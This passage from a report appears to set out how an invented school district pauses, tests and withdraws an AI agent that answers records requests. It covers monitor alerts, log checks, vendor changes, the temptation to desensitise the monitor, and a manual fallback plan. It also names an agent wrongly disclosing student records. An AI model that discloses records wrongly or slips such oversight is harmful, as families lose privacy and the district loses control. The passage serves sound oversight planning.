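- The monitor raises more than ten alerts a day for three days running.
- A night's copy of the log is missing or incomplete.
- The vendor changes the model or adds a tool without notice.
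- Neither of the people who read alerts is at work.

The second condition will tempt the district to make the monitor less sensitive. It may do so only after rerunning its test messages.

A pause ends when someone has found the cause, fixed it and repeated the relevant tests on the list. The district withdraws the agent if the vendor can't explain a wrong disclosure within 30 days, if the same fault discloses a second record, or if the vendor adds an ability that the district can't turn off. It also withdraws the agent if clerks are rewriting most of its drafts at the end of the year, since the agent would then pose risks without saving much work.

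The district needs a practical way to stop using the agent, as well as permission to do so. The Southern Regional Education Board's *AI Procurement Questions* covers contract exits after security breaches and help from the vendor if a product ends. An expert interviewed by Education Week (2025) after the PowerSchool breach urged schools to make back-up plans for products that many districts share. In the invented district's plan, clerks answer messages by hand, using the same 40 prepared answers. The district tries this for one day each term. If the offices can't get through the day's 400 messages, the district knows how many extra people it would need during a long pause.
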